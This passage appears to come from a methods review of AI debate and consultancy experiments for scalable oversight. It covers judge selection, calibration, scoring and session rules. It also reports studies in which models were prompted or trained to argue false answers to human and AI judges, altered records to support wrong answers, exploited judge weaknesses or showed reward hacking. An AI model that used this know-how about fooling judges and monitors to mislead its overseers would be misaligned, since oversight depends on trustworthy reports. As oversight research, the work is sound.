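The team moved to harder questions because judges had done so well with consultants. But Claude 3 Opus refused to take part whenever its instructions implied lying or misleading anyone, so the team had to delete all such language. Even then, it often refused or switched to the correct side on easy questions, which it could usually answer correctly. It did this less on hard questions, but the honest advocate made many more mistakes on them. The team needed questions that the model could answer reliably but would still argue the wrong side of, and found no level of difficulty that met both conditions.

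For each question, they also recorded what the program did at every step, had another copy of Claude 3 Opus alter the record to support the wrong answer, and gave the altered version to the dishonest advocate. This helped only slightly. One consultant in the second pilot claimed that 14 is less than 5 and would not explain why.

Before the pilots, the team tried giving the honest and dishonest advocates different instructions. Each time, this produced easily spotted differences in style or formatting, so in the pilots the team gave both sides the same instructions. Even then, the dishonest side seemed somewhat less consistent, and some judges used this as a clue. But honest advocates also contradicted themselves, and one judge believed a consultant because it repeated the same evidence whatever the question.

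Judges hardly used the search engine, and some searched only for a variable name. This worried the team because a skilled liar could invent a consistent set of false rules for the programming language, and a judge who can't program would need an outside source to find out they were false.

The team dropped the project in that form because they could not get a persuasive dishonest advocate. They did not treat the result as evidence against debate. Their reading seems reasonable even though debate scored below consultancy in both pilots, because judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies, which left debate almost no room to do better.

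The samples are also tiny. The average confidences in the second pilot are only possible if two of the ten consultancies had a dishonest consultant and the judges in those two put at least 75% on the right answer. The one consultancy that a judge got wrong therefore had an honest consultant. Dishonest consultants fooled nobody in either pilot.

The team had not tried fine-tuning GPT-4 (training it further on examples of the task) or using a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained against lying or misleading. They thought industry labs might have such models. They also admitted better prompts might have been enough.

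### Newer models and trained debaters

Later models can argue for false answers, at least on some subjects. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question online quiz while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model than Claude 3 Opus, or another person, who was paid when the quiz taker chose the persuader's answer. When the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. People who chatted with a dishonest persuader also did worse than people who took the quiz alone.

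This is much closer to what an oversight experiment needs than the coding pilots were. But a third of the questions in the pool were forecasts, where the model may not have known it was arguing for a false answer. Claude also became less persuasive as a quiz went on, so judges who take part in many sessions may be harder to fool than the quiz-takers were.

Researchers still have to guard against newer models' tendency to be truthful. Carro and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.5 in 2026, worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would drift toward arguing the same position in different words, so they gave each debater a general stance to maintain. In a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners, for example, the dishonest debater had to argue throughout as if such aircraft had never existed.

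In their consultancies, human judges were right 51% of the time before the session and 49% after it. We would expect this if the consultants were equally persuasive on both sides, or if the judges ignored them. Telling which requires splitting accuracy by whether the consultant argued for the right or the wrong answer.

An advocate defending a wrong answer may also believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that such a debater isn't lying and may argue as well as its honest opponent. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. In the debates, an AI judge found models more persuasive when they defended their own views. But when another model compared pairs of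 arguments, it rated the ones that models had written against their own views as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The questions had no right answers and the judges were AI models, so this is only indirect evidence about how well models lie to people. It does suggest asking a model for its own answer before assigning it a side.

Another approach is to train the advocate to win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on transcripts from the earlier human and GPT-4 debates, so it learned from speakers who had defended false answers as well as true ones. Then they rewarded it for speeches that made an AI judge more confident in its side. Judge accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved, while training consultants to persuade brought no such gain.

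How easily a consultant can mislead also depends on the judge. Before Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time. Honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, so the dishonest ones must have misled it in at least 44% of their sessions. Training debaters to win can teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues report that this happened in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, even though accuracy on math problems improved.

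Researchers don't have to assign a model to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject. In the programming and logic experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the wrong solutions were the stronger model's own mistakes. This tests whether a judge can catch honest errors, but not whether the judge can catch a model that knows the right answer and hides it.

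## Recruiting, training and selecting judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the original debate proposal, and Amanda Askell suggested that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. In their view, judges who give up a bias when a debater points it out reach better answers than they could alone, while judges who accept anything that suits their bias reach worse ones, because debaters learn to play to it. Debate would then work only with judges above some level of ability. Irving and Askell called this an intuition and added that the level might vary a great deal between questions.

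Irving and Askell wanted experiments to find out how well people judge without training, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether training helps, and whether people who judge well on one subject also judge well on others. They hoped researchers could find or train "superjudges", following the example of forecasting research. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept their lead for years. Practice improved their predictions further, and a short course in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results a year or two later.

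They also pointed out that safety researchers can intervene more than most social scientists, who usually study how people behave in everyday life. A team that wants the best possible judgments can train its judges and drop those who do badly, as long as the selection does not introduce bias.

### Three ways to find judges

Later studies have recruited judges in three main ways.

| | Small trained group | Screened annotators | One-off online participants |
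|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
| Number of judges | 19 | 21, chosen from 30 | 507 |
| Sessions per judge | About 22 | About 45 in the main test | 1 |
| Judge learns the right answer | After every session | In the training week only | Too late to use it |

Michael and colleagues employed participants through the university and paid them by the hour, regardless of their scores. A leaderboard of average scores gave them a reason to try hard. The same people debated and judged, so judges knew from experience how a dishonest debater works. The team also scheduled times each week for participants to work together, which kept debates close to live conversation.

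But this approach is slow. Collecting the sessions took from February to August 2023, and the group's membership changed with people's availability. Members of a group this small may also recognize one another's writing. The software hid participants' identities during each session, and afterwards they were asked to guess who else had taken part.

Khan and colleagues recruited judges through Pareto, which finds annotators by referral. They asked for fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning skills, relied on Pareto to vet them, and paid $35 an hour for training, testing and experiments. These judges never debated. They made 6,476 judgments in more than a thousand hours, an average of more than nine minutes each, for more than $35,000 in wages. The team could follow the judges' work for months, but first had to spend two weeks preparing them.

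Online recruitment gives researchers many more people, each of whom contributes little. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people for their first study through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 97% for earlier work on the site. They had calculated that this number would give them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect. Online recruitment also lets researchers choose people by what they already believe, as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did with claims about COVID-19.

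Carro and colleagues gave each participant a single session so that nothing learned in one debate could affect another, but this meant that judges got no practice. They limited debaters to 100 words per turn to hold participants' attention, which left less room for argument than in the other studies.

The online studies come closest to showing how people judge without training. Carro and colleagues' participants were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. That is far below the 84% and 88% that trained judges reached on the science fiction stories, but the subjects and knowledge gaps also differed, so training may be only part of the reason. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants could research an AI model's answers online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong.

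### Screening judges without an answer key

The simplest way to pick good judges is to test them on questions with known answers and keep the highest scorers. Khan and colleagues chose not to, because they wanted a method that would still work on questions nobody can grade. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They recruited 30 people through Pareto.
2. In a training week, each person judged 24 sessions, divided equally among debate and consultancy in their static and interactive versions. The questions came from the easy part of QuALITY and concerned articles from the online magazine *Slate*. After each answer, the judge saw whether it was right.
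3. In a screening week, each person judged another 24 sessions, divided in the same way. These questions came from the hard science fiction set that the experiments would use, and the judges did not see the right answers.
4. The researchers measured how often each person agreed with the consensus of the group. They also read the explanations that judges had to write for every verdict and rated each person's writing as high, medium or low in quality.
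5. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement and everyone with a low rating for explanations. This left 21 people.

The two measures ranked people similarly. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so only one or two of the nine who left could have failed on their explanations alone.

Researchers can use a judge's agreement with the group consensus to estimate accuracy when the consensus is usually right. Suppose the consensus is right on 90% of questions and judges make their mistakes independently. A judge who is right 90% of the time will then agree with the consensus on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a judge who is right 70% of the time will agree on 66%. Researchers can therefore rank the better judge higher without an answer key.

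If the advocates fool most of the group, the ranking reverses. Suppose the consensus is right on only 30% of questions. The better judge now agrees with it 34% of the time and the weaker judge 42%, so the filter would remove the judge who was fooled less often. This could happen on the questions that worry safety researchers, where a capable system misleads most people.

Irving and Askell wanted filters for judges that need no independent source of truth, but said that researchers would need one during the experiment to check whether the filters work. Khan and colleagues made this check after choosing their judges, and found that accuracy ranked people in much the same order as agreement. This supports the method for debates about short stories, where most trained judges do well.

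The screening was probably also fairly imprecise. A judge whose long-run accuracy is 80% will often score anywhere between 70% and 90% on 24 questions by luck. In the later experiments, the software also chose at random which side each consultant defended, so some judges met more dishonest consultants than others. If the screening week worked the same way, some people may have looked worse because they drew harder sessions. Khan and colleagues knew that this made judges hard to compare, so they calculated each judge's consultancy accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two figures.

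Rating explanations has a different weakness, because someone can spot a liar and still write poorly. The ratings may have favored people who write like researchers. The explanations were still useful, because the team later read them to work out why judges had gone wrong.

### Teaching judges to state their confidence

In both studies, judges gave probabilities instead of just choosing an answer. The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

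During the training week, Khan and colleagues showed judges a running score based on a proper scoring rule, under which honest probabilities earn the best average score. The judges found it confusing, and many wrongly concluded that they would score highest by always being as confident as possible. The team removed the score after the screening week and told judges to aim for well-calibrated answers. They also had everyone play a calibration training game from the forecasting website Metaculus, which took one to two hours and was paid at the normal rate.

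Michael and colleagues kept their scoring method. As a judge set the probabilities, a bar graph showed, for each answer, the score the judge would get if that answer turned out to be correct.

Neither approach made judges perfectly calibrated. The NYU judges were overconfident whenever they gave an answer more than 90%. In debates, Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident: they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. A new team could easily copy the calibration game, but should also ask judges early how they think the scoring works.

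### Whether to show judges the right answers

At NYU, everyone in a session saw the correct answer as soon as the judge ended it. The judge then filled in a form explaining why the verdict was right or wrong and rating how sound their own reasoning was. Khan and colleagues stopped showing answers after the training week.

Michael and colleagues wanted to know what debate achieves when everyone plays well. In theory, this means the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. New judges are far from it, and the team could collect only a limited number of sessions, so it used feedback to speed up learning. The team acknowledges that such feedback may not be available when people use debate to supervise a real AI system.

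Khan and colleagues gave two reasons for their policy. They wanted to reduce learning effects, since judges who improve during an experiment make its conditions harder to compare. They also wanted to test whether judges who had learned from easy questions with known answers could handle hard questions without known answers, so judges could not see any answers to the hard questions.

Some of debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy in the NYU results may come from practice. The team developed consultancy only in June 2023 and added GPT-4 in July, after months of debates between people. When regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced at judging human debates but still getting used to consultancies and AI advocates. However, the sessions dealt mostly with consultancy and AI advocates, which would have helped judges catch up.

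Practice is less likely to explain the whole difference because Khan and colleagues found a similar gap. They randomized the order of questions and spread the protocols across each judge's questions, so any improvement with practice should have affected debate and consultancy about equally.

Judges can still learn when the answers are withheld. Khan and colleagues' judges went through 24 training sessions, 24 screening sessions and five weeks of pilots before the main test. Judges can also learn from patterns in the design, so the software drew each consultant's side at random instead of balancing the sides for each judge. If exactly half of each judge's consultants had been dishonest, a judge who had believed the first several would have had reason to doubt the rest.

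Neither team ran the same protocol with and without feedback, so nobody knows how much accuracy feedback adds. A team should probably give judges feedback if it wants to find the best performance people can reach. To learn how a protocol would work on questions without known answers, it should limit feedback to a separate set of training questions, as Khan and colleagues did.

### What practiced judges learn to do

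The NYU group met regularly to review debates and consultancies that had gone wrong, using only stories that every participant had finished with. Michael and colleagues published the resulting advice, which is the best record of what skilled judging involves.

Much of it concerns consultancy. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The advice for dealing with human consultants includes the following:

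- Ask for a lot of evidence, and ask the consultant to extend quotations already given.
- Ask for evidence that disproves the other answer, which is harder to brush off than a request for evidence in its favor.
- Describe how the story would go if the other answer were right, and challenge the consultant to refute it. This makes both honest and dishonest consultants search harder, which gives a liar more chances to slip.
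- Request passages by line number, including random ones from parts of the story the consultant has not mentioned, and ask for an explanation of each. A liar may end up in a contradiction.
- Ask for the beginning and end of the story, up to the limit on quotations.
- Do not trust a consultant merely for being responsive, and do not show frustration.

These tactics don't always work. Asking for the beginning and end of the story did not help the judge in the Pashkov consultancy. But they have a sound basis, because the software verifies quotations, so a judge who chooses which passage to see takes some control away from the consultant. This should also work against a much more capable liar, although a long source text would give the liar more places to hide things.

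Several of the tips for judging AI advocates depended on GPT-4's weaknesses, such as its tendency to reveal that it was lying when asked for a summary. Judges also learned to distrust arguments with few quotations, or with quotations that had little to do with the claims around them, because GPT-4 was bad at misrepresenting evidence convincingly. A judge who relies on these signs will probably do worse against a model that lies well, and teaching the signs in an experiment may make a protocol look safer than it is.

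Irving and Askell had seen a similar problem in their game about a hidden photo. A judge could ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. An honest person can do this easily and a person inventing a picture usually can't, but an AI system might be able to invent details that quickly.

Other tips were about getting more out of GPT-4 in the time available. Judges asked for bulleted lists and for the text surrounding a quotation, and told the model it would lose the vote unless it replied only with quotations. If its replies were still of little use, judges were to consider ending the session with a low-confidence answer. This advice may still be useful with newer models, although a model that lies well can choose quotations that don't expose the lie.

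In debates, the opponent does much of the questioning, and the judge's main job is to pay attention. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in NYU's human debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study, the judge had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence. Of the 16 judges who answered that study's survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations, and 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies.

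The NYU judges also came to vote strongly against any debater they caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. The original debate proposal called for judges to rule against anyone caught lying. Michael and colleagues left this rule out because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and told judges simply to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Voting against apparent liars usually served the judges well, but in some debates they chose the wrong answer because the honest debater had made a mistake or the dishonest one had persuaded them that their opponent was lying.

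### How much judges differ

The top two NYU judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and each judge in the top half scored at least 90%. The whole group was right in 84% of 154 debates, so the judges outside the top two must have been right in about 79% of theirs overall.

The perfect record probably overstates how much better those two judges were. If every judge had a true accuracy of 84%, two people named in advance would get 36 out of 36 only about once in 500 tries. But Michael and colleagues picked out the best two after seeing the results, and someone in a group often has a lucky run. Their statistical estimates point to a smaller spread in human debates, with a fairly strong judge right about 90% of the time and a fairly weak one about 80%. (Here "fairly strong" and "fairly weak" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

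Judges differed much more when they faced an AI consultant alone. The same estimates imply that a fairly strong judge would be right about 97% of the time and a fairly weak one would do little better than guess. These figures are rough because they rest on only 76 sessions, but Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Accuracy varied more between their judges in consultancies than in debates, and the extra variation came from sessions with a dishonest consultant.

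The choice of judges matters most when one person has to question a liar without help. Consultancy results from skilled questioners may be a poor guide to how other people would do, while debate results are likely to carry over better. This would matter if anyone used these methods on a large scale. Irving and Askell thought that training an advanced AI system on human judgments might take thousands or tens of thousands of people, and a project of that size could not rely on a few exceptional judges.

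Both teams had also selected their judges before measuring these differences. The NYU judges were mostly competitive debaters and researchers, and Khan and colleagues had removed the people who agreed least with the rest. Ordinary people probably vary more than the judges in either study.

Whether judging skill carries over from one subject to another is mostly untested. Khan and colleagues' judges moved from easy questions about magazine articles to hard ones about fiction, but the task and the software stayed the same. Neither Khan's team nor the NYU team then moved its judges to a subject such as medicine or law.

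Carro and colleagues tested a different kind of carryover by holding a debate on one claim about a technology and then asking the judge about another claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the change was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). The test also measured whether a corrected belief spreads to related facts, not whether people had become better at judging arguments. Until someone tests that, a team that changes subject should train and screen its judges again, even if they did well on the stories.

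## Setting turns, length, questions and stopping rules

The NYU team developed its session rules through pilots in the fall of 2022. The researchers first debated and judged one another, then brought in the hired debaters. Khan and colleagues kept the basic format but changed several rules.

| Rule | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opening speeches | Simultaneous | Simultaneous |
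| Later speeches | Debater A, then debater B | Simultaneous |
| Limit per debate speech | 750 characters, up to 250 of them quotation | 150 words |
| Limit per consultancy speech | 1,500 characters, up to 500 of them quotation | 300 words |
| Judge's questions | After every round | Between rounds, in the interactive version only |
| End of session | When the judge chooses, at a small cost per extra round | After three rounds |
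| Judge's verdict | A probability for each answer | 5% to 95% in steps of five, but never 50% |

### Who speaks when

In an NYU debate, both debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's. Michael and colleagues had two reasons for this. If one debater went first, the judge would see the question in that debater's terms. A dishonest debater who went second could also build a false account around the honest one. With simultaneous openings, the dishonest debater has to commit to a story before knowing what evidence the other side will present.

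After the openings the debaters took turns, A before B, so that each speech could answer the last one. The team found this easier for the judge to follow. The software still released both speeches of a round together, so that the judge could not read anything into the timing. But B could answer A within a round, and if the judge then ended the session, A never got to reply. Since the team assigned the answers to A and B at random, this advantage should have helped liars and honest debaters about equally often.

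Khan and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in every round. Carro and colleagues did the same because their earlier work on matters of opinion had found that judges can favor whoever speaks second. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous writing with taking turns, using AI models as both debaters and judges. Across nine kinds of task, they found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy.

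Both findings can be true. If judges lean toward the second speaker, and the second speaker is honest half the time, the lean leads to more right answers in some debates and more wrong ones in others, so average accuracy barely changes. To check for this bias, a team should count how often the second speaker wins, as well as how often the judge is right.

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges often changed their verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. Human judges rarely did so when they had a transcript, but they did when they saw only the question and the answers. The usual remedy for human judges is to randomize the order.

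### How long a speech can be

In their pilots, Michael and colleagues found that debaters did not always use the full length of longer speeches, and that shorter speeches sometimes left too little room for a coherent argument. They settled on a limit of 750 characters, or roughly 130 words, and warned that other kinds of questions might need different limits.

A consultant got twice as much space as a debater, so that a round of consultancy could hold as much text as a round of debate. But judges decided how many rounds to have, so the totals still differed. On average, judges saw 5.8% of the story in human consultancies and 3.5% in human debates. They were still less accurate in consultancies, so seeing more of the story cannot explain why debate did better at NYU.

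Khan and colleagues initially set no word limits. Two debaters produce twice as many speeches as one consultant, so debate might have won only because its transcripts were longer. To rule this out, they gave every protocol the same total of 900 words over three rounds, with 150 words per round for each of two debaters or 300 for a single consultant. Debate still beat consultancy by ten points.

Giving debates and consultancies the same total length is a fair rule, but it leaves a debater with less space than a consultant. In a 900-word transcript, the honest debater has only 450 words, while a consultant has all 900, whether honest or dishonest.

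Length limits also matter because AI judges favor longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer speeches won more often with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Without a limit, a prompt change that only made a debater wordier would have seemed to improve its arguments.

Models do not reliably keep to a word count. The team asked debaters for 100 words, but Claude sometimes wrote 70 more. So the software generated three times as many drafts as it needed and threw out any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. If too few were left, it cut the overlong ones short.

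Human judges seem to care less about length. In a survey partway through the pilots, 56% of Khan and colleagues' judges said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all experiments with GPT-4 models, although speeches were 80–110 words long in one condition and 300–350 in another.

The limits are also easy to get wrong in a prompt. In Michael and colleagues' published prompt for their GPT-4 debaters, the list of rules limits quotations to a fifth of the character limit, or 50 words, while a later paragraph allows 250. GPT-4 quoted so little that the inconsistency may not have mattered, but a team reusing the prompt should correct it.

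### Quotations the judge can trust

Both teams let advocates mix free argument with quotations that software checked. Khan and colleagues' software ignores punctuation and capitalization but otherwise requires an exact match with the story. Human judges saw matching quotations in green and the rest in yellow.

In tests by Khan and colleagues, the AI judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw quotations and arguments together, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. The team still used quotations and arguments together in its main experiments, because people find a string of bare quotations hard to read and a real AI system would explain itself. The standard format therefore gives up some accuracy, at least with a model as the judge.

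The check only helps if the judge pays attention to it. When Khan and colleagues tested their first prompt for AI judges by relabeling verified quotations as unverified, the judge's accuracy did not change, whichever debater's quotations they altered. They rewrote the prompt to explain the labels and to remind the judge of them while it reasoned. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the honest debater's were, as it should be if the judge is using the labels.

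People can overlook the labels too, or advocates can work around them. In the NYU consultancy about Pashkov, the consultant copied long stretches of dialogue into the ordinary text of the speeches, where the software did not check them or count them toward the quotation limit. After several rounds the judge objected, "i only want to see yellow," the color that marked checked quotations at NYU. The passages were apparently genuine, but the judge could not tell. A team could prevent this by telling judges from the start to ignore any quotation without a highlight, or by having the software flag long passages outside quotation marks that match the story.

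Checking also doesn't address what an advocate leaves out. Human consultants at NYU used 402 of their 500 quotation characters per round, compared with 362 for human debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's own claims, so the consultant has to keep producing evidence. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent fails to refute it.

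The NYU software helped judges use quotations by giving each one numbers that showed where in the story it came from. In the Pashkov debate, the honest debater used these numbers to point out that the arms sale came before the arrest of the Cubans, and the judge gave this order of events as one reason for the verdict.

In subjects without a source text, a team needs other evidence that the judge can trust. Michael and colleagues suggest running the code in debates about programs and linking to web pages for open-ended questions. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics, and they expect a dishonest debater to invent a consistent alternative without such evidence. Obfuscated arguments appeared in the OpenAI physics debates, which had neither checked evidence nor questions from the judge.

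### Whether the judge may ask questions

At first, judges in the NYU pilots had no role until the end, and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Michael and colleagues describe three problems with this. Debaters could not tell whether they had satisfied the judge on a point, so an opponent could draw them into arguing it repeatedly. Judges were sometimes confused about basic facts of the story, and nobody cleared this up. Debates also often ended too soon because of the curse of knowledge: the honest debater, who had read the story, overestimated how convincing the case would look to someone who hadn't.

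The team then gave the judge a turn in every round, with up to 750 characters for questions and comments. Both debaters could see the judge's current probabilities. A debater who saw the judge at 70% for the other side knew that the last speech had failed and could often tell why.

A long consultancy about a story called "Muck Man" shows how much a persistent judge can learn by asking questions. The judge had to decide whether the main benefit of becoming a "changeling," a person with a surgically altered body, was superhuman powers or efficient labor and a shorter prison sentence. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted a line about the "advantages of changeling bodies." The judge kept asking for the surrounding text, which described how companies had failed to attract workers with high pay and how a new law then let convicts earn their freedom by serving as changelings. The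 judge eventually chose the right answer, though Michael and colleagues say such successes were not typical of consultancies.

In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were as accurate in static debates as in interactive ones, where they could write to the debaters after the first and second rounds. This surprised the team, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. AI judges did slightly worse in interactive debates. Kenton and colleagues gave these results as their reason for leaving interactive debate out of their study.

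There are several ways in which questions could have helped at NYU and not in the later study.

**The debaters' instructions served the same purpose as some of the judge's questions.** Khan and colleagues told their debaters to open with clear context for someone who hadn't read the story, criticize the opponent in the second round and defend themselves in the third. Before the team added these instructions, debaters often repeated their own case and ignored the other side. The NYU pilots had the same problems, which the judge's questions fixed.

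**The pilots changed two things at once.** The early NYU judges could neither ask questions nor end the debate. Khan and colleagues' static debates always ran for three rounds, so an overconfident honest debater could not end a debate early.

**GPT-4 models were poor at answering judges' questions.** NYU judges said it was hard to get GPT-4 to produce new quotations on request. In the AI debate about Pashkov, the judge asked for examples of his tactics, and both sides replied with the quotation they had already used. Khan and colleagues used a better model, but they still attributed many wrong verdicts to honest debaters who chose weak quotations.

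**The test could have missed a small benefit.** Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts across four protocols, about 240 for each. At 88% accuracy, chance could move the difference between two protocols by about six points in either direction. The test would probably have missed a three-point gain from judges' questions.

The two teams also used different standards, with the NYU team reporting that people were confused and Khan and colleagues measuring accuracy. A judge can be confused for a while and still reach the right answer, but take longer and be less confident.

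Whether the judge can ask questions matters more in consultancy, where nobody else challenges the consultant. In Khan and colleagues' static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person read the transcript. Their study therefore compares human questions with a model's questions in consultancy, but human questions with none in debate. A static transcript is cheaper to produce and can go to many judges, and it seems to be enough when the advocates have clear instructions for each round. With human advocates, or in a consultancy meant to test what a careful person can find out, the judge should be able to ask questions.

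### Letting the judge decide when to stop

At NYU, the two debaters could together reveal up to 500 characters of the story per round. After about 55 rounds the judge could have read an average story in full, and the knowledge gap would be gone. Michael and colleagues therefore charged the judge for each extra round, through this score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1, whichever answer is right. A judge who stops immediately with 90% on an answer scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong.

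Under this scoring rule, judges get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a judge is 90% sure. Reporting 90% gives an expected score of 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × (−3.32), or about −0.47. Reporting 99% gives a slightly better score if the judge is right but −6.64 if the judge is wrong, so the expected score falls to about −0.68. The penalty for extra rounds is the same whatever probability the judge reports, so it doesn't affect which report is best.

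A judge can also use the score to decide whether another round is worthwhile. Suppose the judge is at 90%, with an expected score of −0.47 for stopping now. Another round has a five-in-six chance of moving the judge to 98% and a one-in-six chance of moving them to 50%. (These average out to 90%, as they must if the judge's current belief is sensible.) The expected score is −0.14 at 98% and −1 at 50%, so the expected score after another round is about −0.28. That is an improvement of about 0.18, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for the round, so the judge should continue.

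Most of that value comes from the chance of discovering a mistake. Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 because a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if confidence rose by only two points. The arithmetic is correct, since the expected score at 92% is about −0.40. But a judge cannot count on confidence going up. If the next round is equally likely to move the judge to 92% or to 88%, it is worth less than 0.01. To justify the penalty, a judge at 90% must expect the round to shift their confidence by about eight points in either direction, and a judge at 50% by about 13. The penalty therefore gave judges a stronger reason to stop than the team seems to have intended.

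Judges often stopped too soon. In 25% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had ended the session after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately stopped, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. The corresponding figures for consultancy were 8% and 4%. Judges got only about two dozen human debates wrong, so the 25% represents about six debates. The error analysis also covers only wrong verdicts, and some judges who stopped after one round were presumably right.

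Michael and colleagues print one of these debates, about the story "The Avenger." The story opens just after Robert, a man bred for pure logic, has killed his creator, Peter. The question was what we can understand about this scene by the end. The correct answer was that Robert is at odds with himself, and the honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down his cheek. The dishonest debater said that Robert's logic had won completely, and quoted Robert telling Peter that he did not understand hate, fear, joy or love.

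The judge complained that the honest debater was "reliant on early information," put 70% on the wrong answer and stopped, explaining that a follow-up was unlikely. But the dishonest debater had mentioned that the story jumps back in time after the opening. The tear comes early in the text but late in Robert's life, after the speech about logic. The honest debater could have pointed this out in one sentence in a second round. The judge scored −1.74, lower than the score for not choosing.

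The team suspects that the score left out the time and effort of another round. This is plausible, because another round took real effort and the score only affected a place on a leaderboard. "The Avenger" suggests that judges also misjudge what another round would bring, since someone who has overlooked a fact has no reason to expect the next speech to mention it. The team proposes either requiring at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind, or rewarding correct verdicts more.

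Of the four NYU conditions, only human debate beat the score of −1 that a judge could get by stopping immediately at 50%:

| Condition | Average judge score |
|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 |
| AI consultancy | −1.16 |
| AI debate | −1.20 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 |

Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds, but the penalty explains only part of it. Human consultancies averaged four rounds, so the penalty was roughly 0.15 to 0.20. Without it, the average score would still be slightly below −1, even though judges were right 74% of the time. A judge with that accuracy who always reported 74% confidence would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty. The rest of the loss comes from judges who were very confident in a wrong answer.

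The score also counts only the judge's final probability, although debaters see the judge's probabilities after every round. It therefore doesn't reward judges for reporting the earlier ones honestly. Michael and colleagues argue that judges have no reason to misreport them, but a judge might pretend to be undecided to get more evidence out of both sides. Teams that analyze how beliefs change from round to round should ask judges whether they did this.

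### Fixing the number of rounds

Khan and colleagues ended every session after three rounds, partly to avoid the early stops seen at NYU. Three was the fewest rounds that let debaters open, attack and then defend, and it let the judge ask two sets of questions. None of the 16 judges who answered the survey said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

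Tests with AI judges give little reason to run longer debates. When Khan and colleagues ran up to six rounds, the AI judges did best after one or two. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got clearly worse. Kenton and colleagues cut their sessions from three rounds to one and found no significant change in either debate or consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues' AI judge was equally accurate after one speech per side and after two, and they concluded that it was not responding to the rebuttals.

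The number of rounds can still change the comparison between protocols. In Khan and colleagues' test, consultancy became more accurate with more rounds, because consultants defending the wrong answer grew less persuasive under questioning. Debate would therefore look better against consultancy in a study with one round than in a study with six.

Extra rounds may also help judges who cannot work out the answer alone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model called Alice answered a question, a second model called Bob could criticize the answer, and Alice could then reply. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's ratings replace human ones.) The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy was highest when Alice could reply to Bob, lower when only Bob could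 respond, and lowest when Alice spoke alone. The researchers had expected this, because a judge who can't solve the problem has to rely on what the debaters say. Alice's replies also became more aggressive, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

This may be closer than the earlier tests to the position of a person who hasn't read the story, since a capable AI judge can often manage with only the first speeches. There is little evidence from human judges. In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges did no better after reading rebuttals, but they also had access to the story.

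If debaters know that the third round is the last, a liar can save the worst claim for the end, when nobody can answer it. Michael and colleagues prefer open-ended debates for this reason. A team could combine fixed and open-ended debates by setting a minimum of two or three rounds, letting the judge continue after that, and adding a round whenever the judge changes sides. This design, which neither team tried, would also need a maximum kept secret from the debaters.

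## Piloting with people and with model judges

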